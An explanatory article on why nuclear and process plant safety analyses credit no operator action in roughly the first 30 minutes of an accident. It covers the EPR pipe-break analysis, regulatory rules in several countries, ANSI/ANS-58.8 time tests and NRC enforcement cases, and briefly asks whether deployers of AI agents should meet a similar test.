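# Why nuclear and process plants count on no operator action in the first minutes of an event, and whether AI agents need the same rule

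## What does it mean to give an operator no credit?

Engineers who design a nuclear power plant have to show that it would survive a list of possible accidents. They usually assume that for a set time after an accident begins, often 30 minutes, control room staff take no action and automatic equipment alone keeps the plant within its limits. To *credit* an action or a device is to count it as working when showing that a design is safe, so this assumption gives the operator no credit. The *window* is the period, starting at the event or its first signal, in which the designer credits no operator action. Refineries and chemical plants apply a related test before they count a person's response to an alarm as protection. Companies that deploy AI agents now face a similar choice about how much to rely on a person to step in when something goes wrong.

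### A pipe break in a reactor

A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid by holding it at about 155 bar, roughly 155 times atmospheric pressure. The water carries heat from the fuel to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012) is the pre-construction safety report for the British version of the EPR, a pressurised water reactor. It analyses an accident in which one of the pipes returning cooled water to the reactor breaks, leaving a hole of 20 square centimetres, about 5 cm across.

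Water escapes faster than the normal make-up pumps can replace it, and the pressure falls. When the sensors read less than 135 bar, the protection system trips the reactor. A *trip* is an automatic action that takes a system to a safe state when a measured value crosses a limit. Here, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The designers allow 0.9 seconds for the signal, another 0.3 seconds before the rods begin to move, and 5 seconds for them to drop all the way.

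A reactor needs more than shutdown to be safe, because the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at first about 5 or 6 percent of full power, while the water that should remove it is still draining out. At 115 bar, a second signal starts the emergency injection pumps. It also makes the steam generators release more steam, which cools the whole circuit by 100°C an hour and lowers the pressure enough for the pumps to force water in. The designers allow 40 seconds for the pumps to start because they assume the grid has failed and diesel generators must supply the power.

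AREVA NP and EDF ran the calculation for a slightly less powerful EPR and extended the result to the British design by comparison. The analysts allowed 3 bar for uncertainty and assumed that the second signal comes at 112 bar, which the pressure took 296 seconds to reach. The amount of water in the circuit kept falling until about 40 minutes after the break, but the fuel stayed covered throughout. Events unfold faster in other calculated breaks. *Sequence of events in the accident evolution* (2015) gives a timeline in which the reactor trips 16 seconds after the break and the injection pumps start at 47 seconds.

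Alarms sound in the control room while all this goes on. The operators read their instruments, open the emergency procedures and try to work out which accident they have. For this one they rely mainly on two measurements, the water level in the reactor vessel and the gap between the water's temperature and its boiling point. AREVA NP and EDF claim no action from them until 30 minutes after the trip. (British engineers tend to write "claim" where Americans write "credit".)

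The plant does need its operators later. The automatic systems bring it to a controlled state, with the chain reaction stopped, heat leaving the core and the amount of water steady or rising. That state cannot last, because the tanks feeding the steam generators run down and the containment building heats up. A *safe state* is one in which people can leave the system without further harm. To reach it, the operators have to cool the circuit further and connect the long-term cooling system. They may also have to add boron, which absorbs neutrons and keeps the chain reaction from restarting. In a calculation for a more powerful EPR, the operators did nothing for two hours after the trip, then needed five more hours to cool the plant enough to connect the long-term system.

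### The analysis and its pessimism

The pipe break is a *design basis event*, one of a defined list of faults and accidents that designers must show the plant can survive within set limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes how to draw up the list in its 2016 design requirements, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*. Designers start with every foreseeable event that could have serious consequences or has a significant chance of happening, including equipment failures, operating errors, fires and floods. From these they derive the accidents that the plant's safety systems must handle. More severe accidents, such as core melts, fall into a separate category with less pessimistic rules of analysis.

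*Safety analysis* is the work of showing that the limits hold. For the pipe break, one limit is that the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 1,200°C. The equipment credited in the analysis is mainly *safety systems*, which the plant relies on during and after a design basis event to keep the cooling circuit intact, shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or limit a release of radioactive material.

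Even safety systems get only partial credit. The EPR has four sets of injection pumps, but the analysts count on only one. Of the other three, they assume that one has lost its diesel generator, one is unavailable because its diesel is under maintenance, and one pumps its water straight out through the break. They also leave out the plant's ordinary control systems wherever these would help. But they include the electric heaters that normally hold up the pressure, because in this accident the heaters delay the reactor trip and make matters worse.

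The assumption about operators is similar. Analysts leave out a pump to test whether the plant would get through the event without it, and they leave out the operators' help for the same reason. They aren't predicting that the pump will be under repair that day or that the operators will sit idle.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the 30-minute period is a design principle, not the result of a systematic study of how long operators need. The principle rests on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet fully understands what is happening. It applies only to design basis events. When analysts estimate the overall probability of an accident, ONR expects them to use their best estimate of what operators would do and when.

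### What operators may still do

The rule limits what a designer may assume about operator action in the first half hour of an event. It doesn't prohibit the crew from using the controls during that time, or specify what a trained operator who sees a problem should do.

In the 1990s, some nuclear plant owners were replacing automatic actions with operator actions, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to clarify the difference between letting operators act and relying on them to act. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) repeated earlier guidance that operators remain free to put the plant in a safe condition, but that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection." The NRC had approved only a few exceptions when it first licensed the plants, and each needed a justification.

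A case in the notice shows what crediting an action means in practice. In 1995 the owner of the Prairie Island plant found that an emergency water intake, built to survive an earthquake, could not deliver the flow specified in the plant's safety report. The owner wrote a new analysis, which assumed that operators would shut off the less important users of cooling water after an earthquake, and that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would hold for at least an hour to give them time. The NRC concluded that operators might miss a step or take a wrong one, and so cause failures that no one had analysed. It took enforcement action, including a civil penalty, because the owner had changed the basis of the plant's safety without prior review. The dispute was about relying on operators in the safety case to shut off those users, even though doing so may well have been sensible after an earthquake.

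Regulators also insist that operators have the means to act early. By 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated US reactors, had issued guidance on equipping protection systems with manual controls for each protective action. NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft update of that guidance, recommends that the controls be in the control room and within easy reach, and that starting a protective action by hand set off everything the automatic signal would. No single failure should block both the manual and automatic routes. In plants with digital protection systems, the manual controls should connect downstream of the computers' outputs, so that an operator can still start the pumps if the software has failed.

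The one real restriction is that ONR expects the design to prevent operators from switching off or turning down a safety system while its protection signal is still active and the system is responding correctly. Operators may start a system before the automatic signal arrives, and they may step in to restore one that has failed.

### Starting without a person, and lasting without one

If an operator gets no credit, the designer can't count on anyone to press a button, so the safety system has to start automatically. The equipment that starts also needs enough capacity to last until operator action can be credited, without anyone refilling a tank or bringing in a second pump. ONR's example of this capacity is a sufficient volume of cooling water.

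A simple case in another sub-chapter of AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012) puts numbers on both. The reactor has been shut down for some time, its water is at 55°C, and the fuel still gives off 30 megawatts of heat. Then the grid fails and the cooling pumps stop. The water now warms by 0.035°C a second, and the analysis requires it to stay below 95°C. At that rate it would reach the limit in

(95 − 55) ÷ 0.035 ≈ 1,140 seconds,

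or about 19 minutes, which is well inside a 30-minute window. A design that waited for an operator to restart the cooling would therefore fail the test. In the EPR, diesel generators start automatically and restore the cooling within 40 seconds, by which time the water has warmed by only 1.4°C.

Capacity comes next. The analysts assume that only one cooling train, a pump with its heat exchanger, comes back. It removes about 20 of the 30 megawatts, and the remaining 10 warm the water and the surrounding metal by 0.0125°C a second. After 30 minutes the temperature is

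56.4 + (0.0125 × 1,800) ≈ 78.9°C.

At this point the analysis credits an operator with starting a second train. Together the two trains can remove about 50 megawatts, and the temperature falls. If the operator had still done nothing, the water would have reached 95°C about 51 minutes after the cooling came back, so the design gives the operator about 20 minutes beyond the window. A smaller train might have failed the test even if it had started just as promptly.

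Older plants did not always meet both demands. NRC's *Item B-17*, the record of a safety issue the agency identified in 1978, describes pressurised water reactors in which the emergency pumps drew on a storage tank after a pipe break. Operators had to switch the system to recirculating water before the tank ran dry, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. On the EPR, by contrast, the tanks that feed the steam generators hold about 1,500 tonnes of water. In the calculation with the two-hour delay and the five-hour cooldown, the plant used about 600 tonnes.

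### The general principle

The IAEA sets out the reasoning behind this in two paragraphs of *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*. Paragraph 5.11 requires safety systems to start automatically when an event calls for "prompt and reliable action", so that the plant's condition does not worsen. When prompt action is not needed, paragraph 5.12 allows the designer to rely on operators to start systems by hand or take other steps, provided they have adequate procedures and enough time between detecting the event and needing to act. It also requires an assessment of how an operator could make the accident worse by misoperating equipment or misdiagnosing what the plant needs.

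That last condition means that a designer who counts on an operator taking the right action must also consider the wrong ones. The Prairie Island analysis did not do this adequately.

The IAEA does not define "prompt" or state how long is long enough in either paragraph. It leaves the figures to more detailed guidance and to national regulators. Elsewhere in the same requirements, it ranks the ways to deal with an event in order of preference. Ideally, the plant's own physical characteristics prevent any harm. Next come passive features or systems that are already running, then safety systems that have to start up, and finally operators following procedures. The IAEA also wants designers to minimize the need for quick human intervention and to demonstrate that operators have enough time to decide and act.

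### Process plants and AI agents

Refineries, chemical works and other process plants divide the work between people and machines in much the same way. A normal control system holds temperatures, pressures and levels where the operators want them. If a value drifts, an alarm sounds and an operator may correct it. If the value keeps drifting and crosses a limit, a *safety instrumented system* (SIS) carries out a trip. The SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a problem in the control system does not also disable the protection. If a tank is overfilling, for instance, a second level sensor would close the inlet valve whatever the first one was reading. Process engineers generally decide which safeguards to count for each hazard, rather than applying one fixed time window to all of them. They can count an operator's response to an alarm if it fits within the process safety time,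 which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes.

An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, often without a person approving each step. An agent that looks after a company's software might edit code, run commands and change settings on live servers, and it can act many times a second. The company may well have someone who can read the agent's log and shut it down. A nuclear regulator would ask whether the company's case for deploying the agent credits that person. Without that credit, the company would still have its off switch, just as plant operators still have their control room, but it would have to show that the harm stays within acceptable limits even if nobody used the switch for a set time. The question is whether anyone should require this.

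## How long must a nuclear plant manage without its operators?

National regulators that specify how long a plant must manage without its operators usually choose 30 minutes, which ONR regards as internationally accepted good practice for power reactors. But they measure the time from different moments and allow different exceptions. The United States now also has a licensing category for plants that count on no human action at all.

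### The limits in force

ONR judges British nuclear sites against published safety principles, two of which deal with the time before operators act. Under principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically in fast-acting faults, typically those that leave less than 30 minutes to respond. Under ESS.9, they should have enough capacity to last until people step in, a period that paragraph 405 puts at approximately 30 minutes.

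Inspectors apply the 30-minute figure flexibly, as the word "approximately" suggests. ONR expects a new plant to meet the principles so far as is reasonably practicable, but it will consider arguments for a different approach. It applies the principles to every kind of nuclear facility, though it accepts that 30 minutes may mean little at a simple one where few things can go wrong. The owner of such a site has to explain why the figure should not apply.

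*Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021) sets a minimum standard shared by the members of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which include the French, German and Finnish authorities. In reactors that are already running, safety functions must work automatically or by passive means, so that operators need not act within 30 minutes of the initiating event. If a design needs earlier action, the owner must justify it. WENRA expects the justification to rest on clear written procedures that crews regularly practise in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room that can simulate accidents. Control room operators must train in one for at least five days a year.

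SSG-2, the IAEA's guide to accident analysis, gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant, but only as examples of a minimum. Designers have to justify and validate the time they assume for their own reactor. Finland's nuclear regulator gives no number in its guide, *Deterministic Safety Analyses for a Nuclear Power Plant*. The time for thinking and the time for carrying out the action must both be "sufficiently long", and the analyst must justify them.

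South Korean practice shows how much of the figure is convention. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) explains that Korean analysts assume no operator action for 30 minutes in every event outside the main category of loss-of-coolant accidents, however common the event is. One such event is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries some of the reactor's water away for cleaning. The safety analyses of six Korean reactors assume that the operator stops this leak only after 30 minutes, whereas the NRC accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which those reactors are based.

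The Korean rule assumes operators need three times as long, but nobody suggests that they are actually slower. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, objected that the longer assumption makes the calculated consequences worse and reduces the margin between the result and the legal limit. They wanted to use an American standard instead, which allows 5, 10 or 20 minutes for diagnosis depending on how rare the event is, though they accepted that someone should first check whether those times suit Korean plants. They describe the rule's drawbacks for designers fairly, but the six reactors were able to accommodate them, since their analyses already assume the full half hour.

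### When the clock starts

Regulators that agree on 30 minutes can still require different amounts of equipment, because they count from different moments. WENRA counts from the initiating event, while ONR counts from when control room staff learn that the plant needs a safety system.

| | Minimum time before operator action | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | About 30 minutes | Signal to the operator |
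| WENRA | 30 minutes | Initiating event |
| IAEA | For example, 30 minutes in the control room or 60 in the field | Left to the analyst |
| South Korea, as described by Lee and colleagues | 30 minutes | Start of the event |
| Finland, in the guide on Finlex | "Sufficiently long" | Left to the analyst |

The choice matters mainly for slow or hidden faults, because in many other events the alarm sounds almost at once. Suppose a pipe leaks for 12 minutes before any instrument detects it. If the clock starts with the leak, the designer can credit operator action 30 minutes later, when the operator has known about the problem for only 18 minutes. If the clock starts with the alarm, the first credited action comes 42 minutes after the leak began, so the automatic systems need enough capacity to last 12 minutes longer.

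ONR's starting point fits the rule's purpose better, because people can't begin to understand an event until they know something has happened.

### The British timeline in minutes

ONR defines a series of moments in an event, from T0 to T4, and expects the safety case to state when they occur. For example, a plant's cooling water may be slowly warming after a fault. One pump has started automatically, and an operator has to start a second before the water gets too hot. Engineers can calculate how quickly the instruments will raise the alarm and how late the second pump can start. They estimate how long the crew needs by breaking the job into steps or watching operators do it in a simulator.

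The table compares two versions of the event at this plant. In one, the crew needs 18 minutes after the alarm to work out what is wrong and choose a response. In the other, the fault is harder to recognise and they need 41 minutes. Starting the pump takes six minutes in both.

| Moment | Meaning | Easy diagnosis | Hard diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs more cooling | 0 min | 0 min |
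| T1 | An alarm tells the operators | 2 min | 2 min |
| Tp | The operators are ready to act | 20 min | 43 min |
| T2 | The designer may start to claim their actions | 32 min | 43 min |
| Tc | The second pump is running | 38 min | 49 min |
| T3 | Latest moment at which the pump can start | 45 min | 45 min |
| T4 | The plant is in a safe state | 65 min | Limit exceeded |

With the easy diagnosis, the operators are ready at minute 20, but the designer can't claim any action from them until minute 32, half an hour after the alarm. ONR uses this 12-minute margin to judge whether the 30-minute rule adds any caution, and in this case it does. Without the rule, the designer could have claimed a running pump at minute 26, and a plant with less cooling capacity would have passed.

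A second margin of seven minutes lies between the time the pump is running and the deadline for starting it. This has to allow for a crew that works more slowly than expected and for any error in calculating how fast the water warms. ONR suggests varying the estimates to see whether a small delay would lead to a much worse outcome.

The hard diagnosis uses up both margins. After half an hour the operators still don't know what to do. They are not ready to act until minute 43, so T2 moves to that point. They have the pump running at minute 49, four minutes too late, and the safety case fails. The designer would have to provide more water, make the fault easier to recognise or have the second pump start automatically. Thirty minutes is therefore a minimum, and designers can't assume that a crew will have understood every fault by then.

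The window applies once, at the start of an event. If new information an hour later makes the operators think again, ONR does not ask for another 30 minutes, but the owner must still show that the operators have enough time for the new task. ONR also reminds its inspectors that time may not be the main influence on how well people perform. A crew with poor displays or unclear procedures could fail even with more than enough time.

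### Actions outside the control room

Workers carry out some actions at a valve or switchboard elsewhere on the site. The IAEA gives 60 minutes as its example for these actions, but ONR has no equivalent figure and warns that an hour may be too short. When the instruction comes from the control room, ONR wants at least 30 minutes allowed for diagnosis, plus the time to pass on the message, travel and do the work. For example, after 30 minutes of diagnosis, a worker who takes 3 minutes to receive the instruction, 15 to reach a valve and 20 to open it by hand would finish 68 minutes after the alarm.

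Local action must also be safe for the worker. Eskom's *Koeberg Accident Analysis Manual* (2024), which governs accident analysis at a South African plant, allows local action in a design basis accident only if the worker's estimated radiation dose stays below the occupational limit of 50 millisieverts a year.

### Operators after the window

Analysts also differ in how well they assume the operators will perform once the period without operator action ends. At Koeberg, Eskom's analysts assume that the crew makes no mistakes in the actions that bring the plant to its final safe condition. In some countries, according to the IAEA, analysts may count an operator's error as the *single failure*, the one extra fault that they must assume on top of the original event, like the failed diesel generator in the EPR analysis.

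The Koeberg assumption is generous to operators after the first half hour. It gives them little or no credit before then and full credit afterwards, although they can still make mistakes. Because the analysis assumes perfect performance from that point, the plant's probability study has to account for the remaining risk.

### Exceptions to the half hour

For probability studies, ONR expects best estimates instead of the window. In the easy case, an analyst would therefore assume that the imaginary plant's crew is ready at minute 20, include some chance of failure, and ignore the wait until minute 32.

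Severe accidents are also outside the rule. The IAEA lets analysts use best estimates of operators' actions in these accidents, but encourages them to keep some of the caution they use for design basis events where they can. ONR is wary of relying on early action, because operators will have met such accidents only in emergency exercises and perhaps in simulators that model them imperfectly. At Koeberg, Eskom's analysts have to allow for radiation, high temperatures and damage that slows people down. Without a fixed window, the analysis of a severe accident depends more on the analyst's judgement of how people will perform, with little experience to base it on.

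Adding an automatic system to a reactor that has run for decades may be difficult, and the reactor's original safety case may depend on an operator acting early. ONR considers claims that an operator will act early one at a time. The owner has to explain why automating the action is not reasonably practicable and show that the operators have time to spare. The alarm must be hard to miss, the action must be simple, and the operators need regular training that concentrates on the decision to act. Even a trained crew may hesitate over a step that they have never taken in a real event and that could be expensive for the company.

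Eskom has turned this into a procedure. Any time-critical action credited in the first 30 minutes of a design basis accident must fit the minimum times in the American standard, and staff must demonstrate it in a simulator or a dry run. If the action fails either requirement, engineers must find another way to achieve the same result, such as automating the action or reducing the number of steps.

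Instead of testing against the standard, engineers can use measurements of human performance, provided these show with 95 percent confidence that the time is enough. They can also ask for an exception if applying the criteria would make the plant less safe overall. They must document either approach in the safety analysis, so a later reviewer can see which early actions the plant depends on and why someone thought they were acceptable.

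The last exception is for tasks that need almost no diagnosis. ONR's example is a crane driver moving a load. The driver is already at the controls and watching the load, only a few things can go wrong, and each is obvious. Whatever the fault, the right response is to stop the crane. The safety case might therefore credit the driver with reacting in much less than 30 minutes.

This argument works only if several conditions hold at once. ONR looks for a person who is directly involved in the task, receives an unmistakable signal and has little or nothing to decide. The action must be simple, with everything needed for it within reach, no other job competing for attention and clear feedback that it has worked. The exception depends on how much the person has to work out, so a control room operator facing dozens of alarms fails most of these conditions even if the action is only to press a button.

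Evacuation can qualify on similar grounds. At a nuclear chemical plant, workers may protect themselves by making the equipment safe and leaving the building. ONR accepts that this can take less than half an hour if the owner has analysed how long people need to get out.

### Longer windows and passive cooling

A designer can extend the time a plant can manage without its operators by giving the automatic systems larger reserves. In the EPR analysis described earlier, the feedwater tanks could supply the steam generators for hours. But pumps need electricity, and diesel generators need fuel and can break down. *Passive* systems avoid some of these problems by relying on gravity, natural circulation or stored pressure. For example, a tank above the reactor can drain without a pump.

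Such a tank still runs out eventually, and simple arithmetic shows how large it has to be. Turning a tonne of boiling water into steam absorbs about 0.63 megawatt-hours of heat. If a reactor gives off an average of 20 megawatts of decay heat over three days, the water it boils away is

(20 × 72) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 2,300 tonnes.

A claim that a passive reactor can manage for 72 hours therefore depends on the size of a tank, on valves opening when they should, and on what the plant needs at the end of the third day. If someone then has to refill the tank, the designer has only postponed the operators' work.

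Three days is also a useful length of time because a plant that can cope without outside help for that long could wait for a pump to arrive by road. According to the IAEA, some countries count portable equipment in analyses of accidents beyond the design basis after 8 hours if it is stored on the site and after 72 hours if it has to come from elsewhere. The IAEA does not want designers to count portable equipment when they demonstrate that the plant's design is adequate, so the permanent systems have to pass the design basis analysis without it.

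### Plants that credit no human action

The NRC has done more than lengthen the time a plant must manage without its operators. In March 2026 it completed Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors, more than a year before the deadline in a 2019 law, according to *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (Nuclear News, 2026). The rules are optional, and companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

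Part 53 creates a category called the *self-reliant-mitigation facility*. To qualify, a plant must meet its safety criteria for the analysed events without relying on human action to deal with them. The text in force in June 2026, in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, does not specify a time in minutes or hours. The NRC decides whether a design qualifies when it approves the plant's operating licence.

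This demand is stricter than a very long window in two respects. British analysts can leave operators out of the design basis analysis and still count on them in the probability study, but an American applicant must leave them out of both and show in the risk assessment that the plant meets the criteria without human action. The NRC must also be satisfied that no important human action is needed to provide *defence in depth*, the layers of protection that back one another up if one fails.

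The other respect concerns people doing the wrong thing. A 30-minute window protects a plant from an operator who does nothing, but someone could still turn off a pump the plant needs. Under Part 53, the plant must rely on safety features that no credible human error can disable, whether the error is a wrong action or a missed one. Those features also must not need someone to operate them by hand if equipment fails. A designer can meet this test with features that rely on the plant's inherent characteristics, or with engineered protection against human mistakes.

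These plants will still have operators, but they will be "generally licensed" rather than individually licensed as at other plants, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. The NRC is willing to relax their licensing because the safety case no longer depends on what they do in an accident.

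## How does an engineer decide whether an action can be left to the operator?

Most American reactors, unlike the new self-reliant plants, depend on operators for some safety actions, and American designers have no fixed half-hour rule to apply. Designers can use ANSI/ANS-58.8, a voluntary American Nuclear Society standard, to work out how many minutes a particular action needs. If the plant allows that much time, the designer may count on an operator to take the action. If not, the designer has to automate the action or change the system, according to the scope of the standard's 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*.

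### The two time tests

The engineer starts with the time between the beginning of an event and the moment when the plant would exceed a design limit. The engineer then subtracts the time before the first alarm, because nobody in the control room can respond until then, and the time a pump or valve takes to have an effect after someone operates it. The remainder is the time available to the operators.

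*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes the two tests that this time has to pass. *Time test 1* sets a minimum period for diagnosis, during which only automatic systems may carry out the safety actions the plant needs. The operators use this period to recover from the initial stress, work out what has happened and plan what to do. They also check that the automatic systems have started, and start by hand any that haven't.

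*Time test 2* sets a minimum time for carrying out the action. This minimum is a fixed allowance plus some time for each manipulation, such as turning a switch and checking the light or meter that confirms it worked.

The minimum times depend on how often engineers expect the event to happen. The table gives the 1994 edition's values as Lee and colleagues report them. In the table, n is the number of manipulations.

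| Class of event | Expected frequency per reactor per year | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | 1 in 10 or more | 5 min | 1 + n min | 7 min |
| Infrequent | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 min | 3 + n min | 14 min |
| Limiting fault | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 20 min | 5 + n min | 26 min |

An infrequent event that calls for four manipulations would therefore need 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 minutes.

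The last column also gives the times for the letdown line break, the leak for which Korean analysts credit no operator action until 30 minutes have passed. Lee and colleagues assumed that a single manipulation would stop it. Korean analysts class the break as moderately frequent, so the standard would let them credit the operator after 7 minutes. The designers of System 80, the American reactor on which the Korean plants are based, classed it as infrequent, which would raise the time to 14 minutes. Classing it as a limiting fault would raise the time to 26 minutes, even though the alarm, valve and crew are the same in each case. The 10 minutes that the NRC accepted for System 80 matches the diagnosis time for an infrequent event, without the 4 minutes for carrying out the action.

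To apply the tests, suppose that such a break would take a plant past its limit in 25 minutes. The alarm sounds after 1 minute and the valve takes 2 minutes to close, which leaves the operators 22 minutes. The designer may rely on them if the break is moderately frequent or infrequent. If it is a limiting fault, the design falls 4 minutes short. Even an instant alarm and valve would save only 3 minutes, so the designer would have to make the valve close automatically or slow the leak.

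These times apply only to the safety analysis. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) says they are the minimum a plant's design must provide before it can credit an operator action, and that they should not be used to set times in procedures or training.

### From the ten-minute rule to the 2019 edition

Before the standard existed, American designers and regulators often assumed that operators would take no necessary action in the first ten minutes. Bott and Haas reviewed this "ten-minute rule" for the NRC at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the late 1970s. In *Safety Related Operator Action*, they reported that nobody had written the rule down or given a basis for it, and that people frequently used figures other than ten minutes.

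A writing group of the American Nuclear Society set out to replace the ten-minute rule with an agreed standard, known in draft as N660. The first draft, in 1973, kept the ten minutes and covered all accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more automation, so it voted against the draft in April 1974 and suggested very long margins, such as an hour.

The argument went on for years, partly because owners of existing plants might have to install new automatic equipment if regulators applied the standard to them. Without a standard, though, designers and regulators had to settle the same assumptions again for each plant. The writing group knew it lacked the data to justify any particular number, but decided that interim criteria were better than none. The draft it released for trial use in November 1976 had diagnosis times of 10, 20 and 20 minutes for the three classes of event. By 1982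 the draft figures were 5, 10 and 20, the same as in the 1994 table. The allowance for each manipulation later rose from 45 seconds to a minute.

The American Nuclear Society's 1976 draft, *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, applied its time limits only to *required* actions, which are those the design depends on to keep the plant within its limits. An *optional* action may improve matters, but the consequences must be acceptable without it. An *unplanned* action may help in a situation nobody foresaw.

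The required operator actions were hard to identify. Bott and Haas looked for them in safety reports and emergency procedures, and found that very few of the accidents analysed in the reports required any. Some analyses stopped so early that a required action might have come later, and some procedures included steps meant mainly to protect equipment. An engineer applying the standard to an existing plant would first have had to work out which operator actions the plant's safety case relied on.

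Beare and colleagues called the diagnosis times in the draft arbitrary, because the writing group had assigned these constants solely by class of event. The constants made up between 30 and 80 percent of the total time for actions with only a few steps.

The writing group had two reasons for allowing more time in rarer events. The first was that rare accidents tend to be more dangerous, so operators may be under more stress and a mistake could do more harm. Beare and colleagues found this sensible but could not test it in a simulator, where operators know that nothing is at stake. The second was that operators would be less familiar with rare events. Beare and colleagues disagreed, because familiarity comes mostly from training. Every operator practises for a major loss of coolant, although none had seen one at a working plant. They also thought the speed of diagnosis depended at least as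 much on how well the instruments presented the information. In their simulator exercises, crews' response times did not vary systematically with the class of event.

The standard also assumes that a crew first works out what is wrong and then acts. Operators told Oak Ridge's researchers that they often respond to symptoms before fully diagnosing an event, and use the plant's reaction to help diagnose it. Training encourages some of this, since operators memorise immediate actions for particular alarms. Beare and colleagues still thought this two-stage model was good enough for interim design criteria.

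The later editions were based on more data. Lee and colleagues trace the times to simulator measurements sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, and by the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. They describe the times as estimates at the 95 percent level, meaning that about 95 percent of responses should be at least that fast. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* (1991), the writing group reviewed newer industry data before the 1994 revision to see whether the time tests, or the whole approach, needed to change, and it kept the approach.

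The standard also left engineers some room to choose the value of n. The industry paper on which NRC staff (2008) commented points out that the standard does not clearly define a "discrete manipulation". Starting a flow of water, for example, might mean opening two valves and switching on a pump. The paper proposes counting this as one manipulation if all the controls are on one touch screen, and as three if the operator has to move between screens. This is reasonable, because finding a control takes time. But it means two engineers could apply the same table to the same procedure and get different answers, and the difference grows with the number of steps.

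The industry paper went further on diagnosis, arguing that a designer could allow about a minute for it if two separate alarms led operators straight to a procedure they had practised. The paper was considering an accident that coincides with a failure of the digital protection system, a combination for which the NRC permits best estimates. An NRC reviewer replied that instantaneous diagnosis did not seem realistic, because the accident and the failure together would set off a cascade of alarms.

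The American Nuclear Society published the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, in 2019 and reaffirmed it in October 2024. The 1994 edition was a design tool for light water reactors, the usual kind, which are cooled by ordinary water, and covered events in which the reactor trips automatically. The 2019 edition covers any manual action that has a time limit and is connected with a design basis event or with the plant's licensing basis, the commitments on which its licence rests. It also adds work that continues after the design is finished. Besides calculating how long an action needs, engineers identify all such actions at the plant, validate that crews can meet the times, and track the actions in documents.

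### What the NRC checks besides time

An action that passes both time tests must also meet another rule in the standard, which the NRC quoted in its 1997 notice. A designer may credit the action only if "a single operator error of one manipulation" would not take the plant past its design requirements. If turning the wrong switch would do that, the designer can't rely on the operator, even with an hour to spare. This rule partly fills a gap in the early drafts, which set times for correct actions but did not consider the effects of incorrect ones.

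NRC staff use the standard when an owner wants to replace an automatic action with a manual one, or to change the time that operators have. The owner may use times from elsewhere if they rest on an analysis that takes human performance into account. In either case, the staff's review typically covers nine points:

1. the specific actions the operators must take;
2. any harsh conditions they would face;
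3. the routes they would use to get in and out;
4. the written procedures;
5. the training and qualifications they need;
6. any extra people or equipment;
7. the information that tells them the action is necessary and, afterwards, that it has worked;
8. whether they could recover from a credible mistake, and how long that would take;
9. how much the action matters to the plant's overall risk.

Only the eighth point refers directly to time. The others help to determine whether the owner's estimate of the time is believable.

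Prairie Island shows why an owner might rely on operators too readily. The test of its emergency water intake before the plant opened had not verified the flow at low river levels. When the owner tested the intake again in November 1995, the flow was too low even at normal river levels, and the plant came under a licence condition that restricts operation while equipment is deficient. To escape the restriction, the owner then wrote the analysis that relied on operators, which took much less time than new pipework would have.

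The same notice describes a problem at Salem Unit 2, one of the pressurised water reactors where operators have to help switch the emergency pumps from a storage tank to recirculating water after a pipe break. The NRC had approved a semiautomatic switchover meant to keep water flowing to the reactor core without interruption. Some valves move on their own, and the operators carry out more than 10 manual actions, starting when an alarm signals that the tank is low.

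In March 1996 the owner changed the emergency procedures so much that the NRC regarded the result as an essentially new design. Operators now had to respond faster, and in some cases the flow to the core would stop temporarily. For a small pipe break, the owner assumed the crew would have 11.3 minutes to complete the switchover.

NRC inspectors who examined the change in the spring of 1997 found too little evidence that crews could do it. In the hardest case, the valve between the tank and one set of pumps failed to close automatically. The procedures had extra steps for this failure, but the plant's simulator could not reproduce it, so the crews whose performance supported the new time had never had to perform those steps. The owner's analysis also left out credible mistakes that could slow crews down.

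The 1994 table gives a rough idea of how tight 11.3 minutes was. This comparison is an illustration, and the NRC did not make it in the notice. Suppose the new procedure still needed ten manipulations, and that the operators already knew they had a pipe break when the tank alarm sounded, so that they needed no time for diagnosis. The table would then allow

- 3 + 10 = 13 minutes if the break counts as an infrequent event;
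- 5 + 10 = 15 minutes if it counts as a limiting fault.

Both totals exceed 11.3 minutes, even without the extra steps for the stuck valve. With the full diagnosis time, they would be 23 and 35 minutes. An engineer could bring the figure below 11.3 minutes by grouping several controls into one manipulation, so the table can't prove that the crew would have failed. But it suggests that the owner needed good evidence from a simulator, which the inspectors found missing.

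Some added tasks do not raise these concerns. In another case in the notice, an owner increased the number of steps needed to start the system that takes samples after an accident. The NRC did not object to the owner making the change without its prior approval, because the system did nothing to control an accident, operators had other ways to take samples, and a mistake would have had a negligible effect on the accident's consequences.

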